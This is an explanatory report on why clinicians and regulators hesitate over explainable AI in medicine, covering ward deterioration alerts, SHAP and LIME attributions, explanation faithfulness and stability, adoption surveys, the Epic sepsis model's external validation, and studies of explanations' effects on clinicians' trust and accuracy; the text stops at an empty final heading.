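# Why clinicians and regulators hesitate over explainable AI in healthcare, and what unstable explanations do to trust

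## What an AI explanation is and what trusting it means

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to show why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A machine-learning model is software that derives its rule from past records, and the rule is often too complicated for anyone to follow. This is a problem in medicine because clinicians are responsible for what they do with a model's advice. Many researchers have proposed explanations as the remedy, but others doubt that the explanations should be trusted.

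### An alert on a hospital ward

A nurse on a general ward receives an alert from software that rates one of her patients at high risk of deteriorating, which here means dying or moving to intensive care within 24 hours. Below the score, the screen lists three inputs that "drove" it: a raised lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), a fast respiratory rate and low blood pressure.

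The patient is invented, but real hospitals have similar software. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a ward alert that turns 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results and the time of day, into a score from 0 to 100. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes MyRiskSurgery, a tool for surgical patients that shows physicians the top three inputs behind its estimates. Both are clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a specific patient.

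eCARTv5 is also a black-box model, one whose route from input to output a person cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two ways for a model to end up like this: either the function is too complicated for a human to comprehend, or it is proprietary. eCARTv5 combines a long series of decision trees, so complexity alone would make it opaque. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a rival deterioration index that is much simpler in form. Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, describe it as a logistic regression on 31 measurements, which is close to a weighted sum. If outsiders cannot follow that one, ownership is the likelier reason.

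An interpretable model, by contrast, is simple enough for people to read its actual calculation. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and a nurse can do the sum without a computer. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with other scores, including three proprietary ones, on 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut's Yale New Haven system. On a scale of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, NEWS reached 0.829. Of the proprietary scores, eCARTv5 reached 0.895, the Rothman Index 0.828 and Epic's index 0.808. Four of the paper's nine authors helped to develop eCARTv5, which is a reason for some caution about its lead but little reason to doubt the result for NEWS. Rudin holds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on orderly data with meaningful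 inputs. The Yale results fit her view for the Rothman and Epic indexes, but not for eCARTv5.

### Kinds of explanation

For a black-box model, developers usually add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model has given its output. The list under the nurse's alert is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to this one prediction. For an image, the scores appear as colours on a heat map, or saliency map. Gambetti and colleagues found such maps in wide use on chest X-rays, for instance to mark the regions of the lung behind a COVID-19 finding. Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which part of a picture a network uses but not how it uses that part. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

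The nurse could instead receive other kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output. For example, the alert would not have fired if the respiratory rate had been 18 instead of 28. An explanation by similar examples shows earlier patients with comparable readings and what happened to them. A written explanation gives reasons in prose. Language models now produce these easily, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such text can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

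All of these can be local, meaning they concern one patient. Developers also publish global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour overall. Churpek and colleagues report that, across all patients, the most important input to eCARTv5 is the highest respiratory rate of the previous 24 hours. That ranking may not hold for an individual patient, whose score might depend more on her blood pressure.

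### How SHAP and LIME score an input

An attribution method has to divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, which is difficult because the inputs interact. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now one of the most common methods in medical research. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which game theory uses to split a joint payout among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the payout is the change in predicted risk.

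An example with two inputs, lactate and respiratory rate, shows the arithmetic. With neither input known, the model predicts a risk of 10%, the average over all patients. It predicts 25% with lactate alone, 20% with respiratory rate alone, and 45% with both. The increase of 35 percentage points has to be divided between the two inputs, but how much each one adds depends on which is added first.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Points to lactate | Points to respiratory rate |
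|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 15 (from 10% to 25%) | 20 (from 25% to 45%) |
| Respiratory rate first | 25 (from 20% to 45%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Average, the Shapley value | 20 | 15 |

The averages add up to the full 35 points. On their own, lactate and respiratory rate contribute only 15 and 10. The other 10 points come from the combination of the two, and the Shapley value gives half of them to each input. Under a different convention, such as using only the first order in the table, respiratory rate would rank above lactate on the nurse's screen.

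For any number of inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where F is the set of all inputs, S is a set of inputs already known, and v(S) is the predicted risk when only those are known. The square bracket holds what input i adds to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i; with two inputs it is always one half.

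Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes to give that input a larger effect. The proof is a good argument for using Shapley values to share credit among inputs, but it doesn't settle how to treat an input as unknown when the model needs every input. Lundberg and Lee average the predictions over the values that the missing inputs might take. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, but lactate and respiratory rate are related in sick patients. A model with 97 inputs also has about 1.6 × 10²⁹ combinations of them, too many to compute in full, so SHAP software either samples the combinations or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

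*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which approximates how the model behaves for cases similar to a given patient's. LIME generates many random variations on the patient's data, runs the model on each, and counts the variations closest to the real patient more heavily. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's example of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Because the variations are random, a second run can give somewhat different weights. The same is true of versions of SHAP that use random sampling.

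Even an exact attribution describes the model rather than the patient's body. Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment*, built a model for a Queensland hospital that predicts, two to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's vital signs will cross the ward's existing alarm limits. For one patient, a low respiratory rate had the largest Shapley value, and oxygen saturation, supplemental oxygen and low blood pressure also contributed. The researchers took this to indicate respiratory failure, such as an excess of opiates would cause. They may well be right, and a doctor could reach the same view from the chart. But the attribution shows only which readings changed the model's prediction, and vital signs are likely to rank highest in a model that predicts vital-sign alarms. Somebody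 still has to check the clinical inference about opiates.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. People often confuse the two.

Rudin gives an example of unfaithfulness from criminal justice. A model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race. That explanation would be false because the first model does not use race.

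To illustrate plausibility, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to accept answers whose maps look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though no map reflects how the model reached its answer. So a trial in which people do better with explanations does not prove that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the person who receives it has no reason to look further.

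An explanation is stable to the extent that it stays the same when something that should not matter changes. Suppose the ward patient's heart rate goes from 95 to 96, her predicted risk stays the same, and lactate drops from first to third on the list. One of the working assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg find in the literature is that similar cases with similar outputs should get similar explanations, and under that assumption the drop counts against the method. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that the model itself may behave abruptly at that spot, in which case a faithful explanation has to change abruptly too. The model's behavior can't account for the change when the model and the patient's data stay exactly the same and only the random seed (the number that starts a program's random draws) differs. Stability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness,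 since a display that named respiratory rate for every patient would be perfectly stable whatever the model relied on.

Explanation disagreement is a separate problem that arises when different methods, such as SHAP and LIME, give different explanations of a single prediction. Bove and colleagues note that this can happen even if both methods are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions.

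### Trust, reliance and two hesitations

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, and reliance is acting on its output. A nurse who has little trust in a ward alert may still follow it because hospital policy requires her to, while a doctor who trusts it may never use it. Usage varies across the literature. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) draws on philosophers who treat reliance as a kind of confidence based on past performance. The behavioural sense is more useful here because an experimenter can observe it.

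A clinician relies on a tool appropriately by following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Nobody at the bedside yet knows whether it is right, so the clinician has to go by the evidence. That evidence includes validation, which tests the tool on patients and settings other than those it was built on, and how often its alerts prove right. At a moderate threshold in the Yale data, patients deteriorated within 24 hours after 17.3% of high scores from eCARTv5 and 6.3% of those from Epic's index. Figures like these justify a prompt visit to the patient but would not justify starting a treatment. AgileMD's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, the vendor's own description of the product, rules out therapeutic decisions based solely on the score.

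Holdsworth and colleagues planned an alert for an academic hospital that hid patients' individual scores, because Epic's index had performed modestly in their own validation. The alert told staff only that a flagged patient had a 1 in 5 chance of needing the rapid response team or intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours. Staff were to assess the patient first and then agree on the likely reason for the deterioration. This design guards against automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. Ignoring a correct alert can harm a patient just as much. Gambetti and colleagues conclude from 31 evaluations that explanations often raise clinicians' trust, but more trust is an improvement only where the tool is reliable.

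Clinicians and regulators may doubt an opaque AI tool because they cannot see how it reaches its output. They may also doubt the explanation that comes with it, because they cannot tell whether it matches what the model did. Better explanations might ease the doubt about opacity, but only for people who trust the explanations.

Some philosophers think the demand for explanations is misplaced. Alex John London, as reported by Mattioli and Pelillo, argues that accuracy should come before reasons, because medicine has long used treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands. His critics, among them Christian Herzog, reply that accuracy alone is not enough for trust and that clinicians also need justification and accountability. Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a user who cannot tell which cases those are can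 trust neither the explanation nor the model. A 10% error rate does not by itself rule out trust, since doctors make good use of tests that err as often. But a laboratory test has a known error rate and can be checked against a later diagnosis, and a clinician reading a list of three inputs normally has neither safeguard. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a compromise: because every simplified account loses something, researchers should measure how faithful an explanation method is for a given model and type of case, and say when it is faithful enough to use. They think claims that a model is inherently interpretable need testing too.

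### What people want an explanation for

How faithful an explanation must be depends on its use. The nurse and the ward doctor want help in acting on a case. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, physicians need causal detail that can justify an intervention, which is more than a feature attribution contains. Its list of inputs can at best direct their attention to something worth examining.

Developers and hospital data teams want to catch errors. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a model in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis, only because of how the data were assembled. An attribution that ranked the identification number first would have exposed this problem, which an accuracy figure would have missed. An imperfect explanation can be enough for this purpose because the team can test the suspicion directly.

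Doctors also have to justify decisions to patients, and lenders to applicants. A US lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice stating its reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists persuasion among the purposes of explanations and treats plausibility as an incentive of the person explaining. A lender or hospital that can choose among several plausible explanations has some reason to choose the most comfortable one, and the applicant or patient has little way of noticing.

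Regulators and internal auditors assess a whole system, often by reviewing thousands of individual explanations. They may want to know whether a tool uses a forbidden input or treats two groups of patients differently. Stability matters to them as much as faithfulness. If the explanation for a single case can change with the random seed, an auditor who finds different reasons in two patients' files cannot tell whether the model treated the patients differently or the explanation method drew different samples.

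## How far medicine has adopted machine-learning decision support

Medicine has a reputation for adopting AI more slowly than other industries, and surveys from 2025 and 2026 largely support it in diagnosis and treatment. But doctors have quickly taken up AI for paperwork and for reading research, and most American hospitals already use risk scores like the one behind the ward alert. Any single adoption figure for medicine therefore depends on which of these tasks it includes.

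### What doctors and nurses use

The American Medical Association, a professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. Of the 1,342 who answered a question about which of 17 AI uses they had brought into their practice, 72% had adopted at least one, compared with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

The association announced the results under the title *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, based on a higher figure of 81% that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. A doctor who doesn't know whether her practice has any AI is probably not relying on it, so 72% is the better number. The association also claims that use has doubled since 2023, but this compares the 81% with an earlier 38% from a questionnaire that had no "unsure" option. Growth from 48% to 72%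 is evidence of change, though the 2026 list of uses was longer and the count included partly completed questionnaires. The association itself warns against strict comparison between years.

The increase differs a great deal by task:

| Use in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 30% |
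| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Only assistive diagnosis is plainly clinical decision support. Draft care plans come close, but research summaries cover the literature rather than a particular patient. Use of assistive diagnosis rose by 5 percentage points in two years, while use of research summaries rose by 26. Physicians expected the difference to persist. Among those who considered assistive diagnosis relevant to their work, 45% already used it or expected to start by the end of 2026, compared with 70% for research summaries.

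Elsevier, a publisher that also sells decision tools to hospitals, surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries and found that 49% use AI at work (*Clinician of the Future 2026*, 2026). The share was 57% among doctors and 41% among nurses, according to its press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026). These figures are compatible with the AMA's, because Elsevier's sample includes nurses and many more countries, and the AMA gave its respondents a list of named uses, which may have reminded some of software they would otherwise have forgotten.

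Of the clinicians in Elsevier's survey who used AI for work, 56% frequently used general tools such as ChatGPT, but only 34% frequently used tools built for clinical work, up from 22% a year earlier. That 34% is about one in six of all the clinicians surveyed. Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds* reports that doctors used the clinical tools mainly for decisions and second opinions on complex cases, while nurses used them mainly to monitor patients and make decisions about their care. Elsevier has a commercial interest in the growth of these tools, so independent confirmation would help.

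Far fewer clinicians trust AI tools than use them. Rai reports in *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* that only 37% of Elsevier's respondents called AI tools trustworthy. The share was 54% in Japan and 49% in China, but 21% in the United Kingdom and 19% in the United States. Yet Fierce Healthcare notes that clinicians in North America used specialised clinical AI tools more than clinicians in any other region. A doctor can use a tool without trusting it much if she can check its output, for example by reading a paper that a chatbot found for her.

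A Chinese survey of 5,000 doctors had similar results. City News Service's *Rx for Medical AI* reports that 91% had used AI tools or were familiar with them, a much weaker test than regular use. The researchers surveyed members of a digital platform for physicians, who are probably more comfortable with software than other doctors. Even so, 83% agreed that AI is a powerful assistant but that final decisions should stay with doctors. Li Zheng, who led the research, thinks doctors accept AI first where they can easily check its output, as in documentation, information searches and preliminary image screening.

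### What hospitals have installed

Hospitals report using predictive models at a much higher rate than individual doctors report using diagnostic AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey for the US government's health technology office. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic health record, up from 66% the year before. Among those users, about 92% predicted risks for inpatients (roughly two thirds of all hospitals) and about 45% used models that recommend treatments.

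The survey's definition of predictive AI covers traditional statistical methods as well as machine learning, so a logistic regression such as Epic's deterioration index would count. It also covers administrative tasks, where use grew fastest. The share of users with models for billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year. Only about half of the hospitals responded, so Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences between those that replied and those that did not.

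Much of the variation between hospitals is related to their ownership and their software supplier. In 2024, 86% of hospitals belonging to a multi-hospital system used predictive AI, against 37% of independent hospitals. The figure was 90% among customers of the leading supplier of health records and 50% among customers of all other suppliers. Four fifths of the hospitals with predictive AI had models from their record supplier. Large hospitals are more likely to use such models anyway, so the supplier may not account for the whole gap. But the pattern suggests that adoption often reflects a hospital's purchase of a record system more than its clinicians' confidence in any one model. Chang and colleagues counted hospitals that had installed the software, whether or not staff acted on its alerts.

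Generative AI, the kind that writes text, started later. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had it in their health record systems in 2024 and that another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. The "half" in the headline includes all the hospitals that only planned to add it, and such plans are often delayed.

### The count of authorised devices

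The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the medical devices containing AI that it has authorised for sale. IntuitionLabs, a technology company, counts 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026. The list had 1,451 entries at the end of 2025, about 76% of them in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that also found devices concentrated in specialties that rely heavily on images, and few devices in many specialties that treat large numbers of patients.

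The FDA cautions that its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* is incomplete. The agency finds devices by looking for AI-related terms in public authorisation summaries, and it encourages manufacturers to supply information that would make this easier. More importantly for measuring adoption, the list counts products, not the hospitals that use them, so a device can be listed for years without having a buyer.

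The list also omits the tools that doctors have taken up fastest, chatbots that summarise research for them. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, no authorised device used generative AI as of September 2026. The list does include more than a thousand radiology products, whether or not anyone uses them.

### Medicine compared with finance

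Finance is a useful comparison because it also makes high-stakes decisions about individuals and answers to regulators. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. For the period ending 3 May 2026, its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 33.9% in finance and insurance and 19.8% across all firms. The article has no figure for health care, but Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the same survey, puts health care and social assistance at 20.2%. By 4 October, health care and social assistance had reached 27.6%, compared with 24.6% for all firms. The Bureau then reworded its question, and in the period to 1 November the two figures were almost equal, at 25.3% and 25.0%.

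On this measure, medicine is well behind finance but level with American business as a whole. The measure is crude because it counts AI use in "any business function", including billing and drafting emails, and because the health care and social assistance sector includes child care. Within the sector, nursing homes and other residential facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

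The count also gives a two-doctor practice the same weight as a large hospital group. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but weighting firms by number of employees raised the figure to 32%. Among very large firms in finance and two other knowledge-intensive sectors, it was between 50% and 60%. This helps explain how 71% of hospitals can use predictive models when only about a quarter of health care businesses report any AI.

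In surveys of individual workers, too, people in finance and professional services are the most likely to use generative AI at work, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), which compares five sectors, including health care.

PYMNTS's *Financial Services Pulls Ahead in the Enterprise AI Race* compares sectors by task. Its March 2026 survey asked technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue about 75 tasks. At least half of the finance and insurance companies used AI for each of 27 tasks, compared with 10 tasks in health care. This is closer to the question here because it measures how widely companies use AI as well as whether they use it. But the survey had only 60 respondents, 20 per sector, so a couple of different answers could change whether a task reached the 50% threshold.

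The highest figure for finance comes from Britain, where 86% of 196 firms told the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that they used AI, according to the Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put the share at 75% two years earlier. The Legal 500 warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe only the participating firms. The 86% is also not directly comparable with the 71% for American hospitals, because the hospital figure is two years older and covers only predictive models in the health record, while the British firms could count any AI.

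Financial firms are also careful about what they let AI decide. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) describes their use of agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own. Four fifths of respondents had deployed agents, but most of these agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to make decisions such as approving an outcome for a customer or executing a trade. The Chinese doctors similarly welcome AI as an assistant but keep the final decision.

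Credit scoring is a partial exception, since PYMNTS lists credit risk assessment among the most common uses in finance, and a score can decide whether someone gets a loan. But a lender sees within a few years which accepted applicants repaid, and it can test its model on many thousands of them. A hospital often has fewer cases and must judge a prediction after staff have already intervened. If an alert brings a doctor to the bedside and the patient recovers, the record doesn't show whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

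### What clinicians say holds them back

Most of the evidence on barriers comes from surveys that asked clinicians what would persuade them to adopt AI or trust it more. The table lists the main answers, but their order is partly a matter of judgement because clinicians were answering different questions.

| Barrier | What clinicians answered |
|---|---|
| Validation | 88% call it important that a trusted body validates a tool's safety and efficacy and monitors it over time (American Medical Association) |
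| Privacy | 86% call assurances of data privacy important (American Medical Association) |
| Liability | 31% put clear liability rules first among seven regulatory actions, more than chose any other (American Medical Association) |
| Workflow | 64% say ease of use affects their confidence in AI (Rai) |
| Training | 92% want more education and training (American Medical Association) |
| Explanation | 61% say transparency affects their confidence in AI (Rai) |

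Validation and privacy rank so closely that their order depends on which answers are counted. Privacy leads by 70% to 66% if only "very important" counts. Privacy concerns also depend on who supplies the tool. In the AMA's survey, 71% of physicians were concerned about tools from outside their institution and 42% about tools their institution provided. A hospital can therefore address some of these concerns by offering its own tools, without changing the models.

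When physicians could choose two kinds of evidence they look for in validating AI, half chose peer-reviewed literature and 40% chose US clinical trials. They wanted their standard malpractice insurance to cover the use of AI, and to know who is legally responsible when it goes wrong. The AMA also lists integration with the health record among the top requirements. Training is limited, since 27% had received none and only 11% of the others had received a lot from any source.

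These surveys are a poor way to measure demand for explanations. The AMA asked about 21 features of a tool, and a majority rated all but two of them important, which suggests that respondents found it easy to say yes. The two exceptions appear to be recommendations from practice leaders, at 48%, and use by other physicians, at 44%. The published report charts four of the 21 features, none of which concerns explanations. Physicians had to rank the seven regulatory actions, which is a better test, but none of the seven would require a tool to explain its output.

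In Elsevier's survey, 61% of respondents chose transparency, nearly as many as the 62% who chose safety. But "transparent" can mean several things, and Elsevier reports in its press release that over 60% of doctors and nurses would trust AI more if its answers came with transparent citations of high-quality research. A citation lets a doctor check a claim against its source but doesn't show how the model arrived at the claim, so support for citations isn't evidence that clinicians want feature attributions.

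Clinicians' behaviour is further evidence that opacity alone does not stop adoption. The uses that grew fastest among American doctors are typically performed by large language models, whose calculations nobody can follow. Adoption is slow in diagnosis, where mistakes are harder to catch than in a summary and doctors might insist on explanations because errors do more harm. But explainability is not among the four hurdles Li names for AI that enters diagnosis and treatment in China: clinical validation, access to hospital systems, the allocation of responsibility and hospital procedures. She does complain that the answers of general models can be impossible to trace, yet she requires a tool that changes a patient's treatment to be regulated, medically trained and clinically validated.

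Lack of explanation therefore looks like one of several barriers, and probably not the main one. It may matter more than would be expected from its rank in the table, because it affects some of the others. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may want reasons to record in the patient's notes, and a hospital may use explanations to find out why a tool fails during validation. Trials that compare clinicians' decisions with and without explanations are a better guide to how much explanations change those decisions than surveys, which can't settle the question.

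### The Epic sepsis model

The history of a widely used sepsis alert shows why clinicians put validation first. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic supplied hospitals with a model that regularly calculated a sepsis risk score from data in the health record. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it before independent researchers published a large test of its accuracy.

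Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%. The researchers compared the scores the model had produced before the onset of sepsis with whether sepsis followed. The model's ranking accuracy was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Epic's own documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

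The practical results were worse than readers might expect from that number. At a score of 6, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 843 of the flagged stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and in most of those the staff had already given antibiotics in good time. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

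Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The study covered a single institution, and the model may have done better elsewhere. But hospitals had bought it as a working product, and without running their own tests they could not know how well it would perform for them. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

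Explanations could have helped a little here. STAT reported that the new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on these orders will often raise the alarm late. A careful reader would have noticed this weakness if a faithful attribution had listed antibiotic orders near the top. The attribution would not have shown that the model missed two thirds of the cases, because finding that out required comparing the model's scores with patients' outcomes. A nurse who ignored the alerts after a few weeks of false alarms had good reason to distrust them, and a clear list of inputs under each alert would not have changed that.

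Many hospitals now do some testing of their own. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most of them, up from 63% a year earlier. Fewer hospitals, 58%, monitored all or most of their models after installation. In 15% of hospitals, the person who answered the survey did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy. MedTech Dive, reporting on a study of the 2023 data, notes that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally. Hospitals that buy models need local testing at least as much, because those models were probably built on data from other hospitals' patients.

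## What explanations do to clinicians' trust and accuracy

Clinicians who see an explanation beside an AI tool's output usually say they trust the tool more. Their decisions improve less consistently, and the explanation seldom helps them notice when the tool is wrong.

### Effects on reported trust

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace much of the field to a 2016 programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which made users' trust its central objective. In many later studies, researchers simply asked users whether an explanation had raised their trust.

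Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of explanations for AI that analyzes medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found an increase, 7 had mixed results, 1 found no effect and 1 found a decrease. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found a less consistent pattern in ten studies of clinicians. Trust rose in five, did not change significantly in three, and rose or fell in the other two depending on the explanation. Complex or contradictory explanations tended to lower trust. Gambetti and colleagues report that explanations often increase clinicians' mental workload.

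Some of this evidence is weak even as evidence about trust. One of the five positive studies in Rosenbacke's review surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were also more willing to trust and use them. General enthusiasm for AI could account for both. Another of the five did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

Trust fell in only one imaging study, and the drop was sensible, because the ten radiologists who examined its heat maps for prostate scans complained that the maps marked the wrong places.

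Trust may also depend on whether the tool's output matches the clinician's own judgment. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites a psychiatric tool that doctors felt comfortable using, partly because its recommendations "never surprised" them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' trust was higher when their own reasons overlapped with the AI's, though the correlation was only 0.087. A tool is most useful when it detects something the doctor has missed, and in those cases the doctor can't use agreement to judge whether the tool is right.

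A recent study of ward alerts illustrates what trust ratings can and cannot establish. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) built a model similar to eCARTv5 and showed its predictions for five synthetic patients to 39 nurses and physicians. For each patient, participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule-based explanation, in random order. The rules gave conditions sufficient for the prediction, such as a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92.

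After each explanation, participants rated how much they agreed that it had increased their trust in the model's predictions, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules, so even the highest average was only about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". Attributions kept a small, statistically significant lead after adjustment for differences between participants. When participants rated the three kinds of explanation again at the end of the study, attributions still had the highest average, but their lead was no longer significant.

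All five patients were at high risk, and a clinician had checked that they appeared to be. The model therefore never raised a false alarm, and the study could not test whether explanations would help participants reject one. But the explanations did influence how participants saw the patients. Participants ranked the five signs they considered most important before and after each explanation, and an attribution changed 0.81 of these rankings on average. Brown and colleagues regard this influence as a possible benefit, similar to a second opinion. If the model had been wrong, though, the same influence could have drawn attention away from the signs that mattered.

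### Effects on decisions

Ud Din and colleagues found 34 studies that measured decisions directly, mostly through diagnostic accuracy. Performance improved in 23, did not change in 4 and got worse in 1. The other 6 had mixed results, often because clinicians did better with an explanation when the model was right and worse when it was wrong.

The figure of 23 overstates what explanations achieved, because some of the studies attribute the effect of the AI's advice to the explanation. In one of the 23, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times: alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. Ud Din and colleagues count the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but the prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points. The remaining 0.8 points, about seven of 875 readings,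 were not statistically significant. Of the decisions surgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

Researchers have to compare the same advice with and without an explanation to isolate the explanation's effect. Studies that only compare doctors given explained advice with unaided doctors cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, even if many of them report an improvement.

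About two thirds of the 51 studies also had ten or fewer participants, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of them at high risk of bias. With ten participants, only a large effect is likely to be distinguishable from chance, and journals may be more willing to publish a large effect than no effect. Published successes could therefore outnumber published failures even if explanations did little. A simple count of studies also gives one with six clinicians the same weight as one with sixty.

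Only four of the 51 studies tested explanations with real or nearly real patients, and their results conflict. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during routine COVID-19 work and did not change their diagnoses. Another, at three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis.

Some experiments that compare explained with unexplained AI advice favour explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* describes a test in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Some received AI advice without explanations, and others received it with them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and healthy images that a reader classifies correctly, was 79.1% without explanations and 83.8% with them. The difference of 4.7 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to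 8.3, so the true benefit could be small or large.

Both groups detected disease equally often, at 90.4%, so the gain must have come from healthy images. Radiologists classified about 77% of these correctly with explanations and 68% without. Fewer false alarms would spare patients unnecessary scans. The explanations may have helped because a radiologist can look at the area the AI marked as a lesion and see whether anything is there, whereas many other diagnoses are harder to check.

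### An experiment with a deliberately biased model

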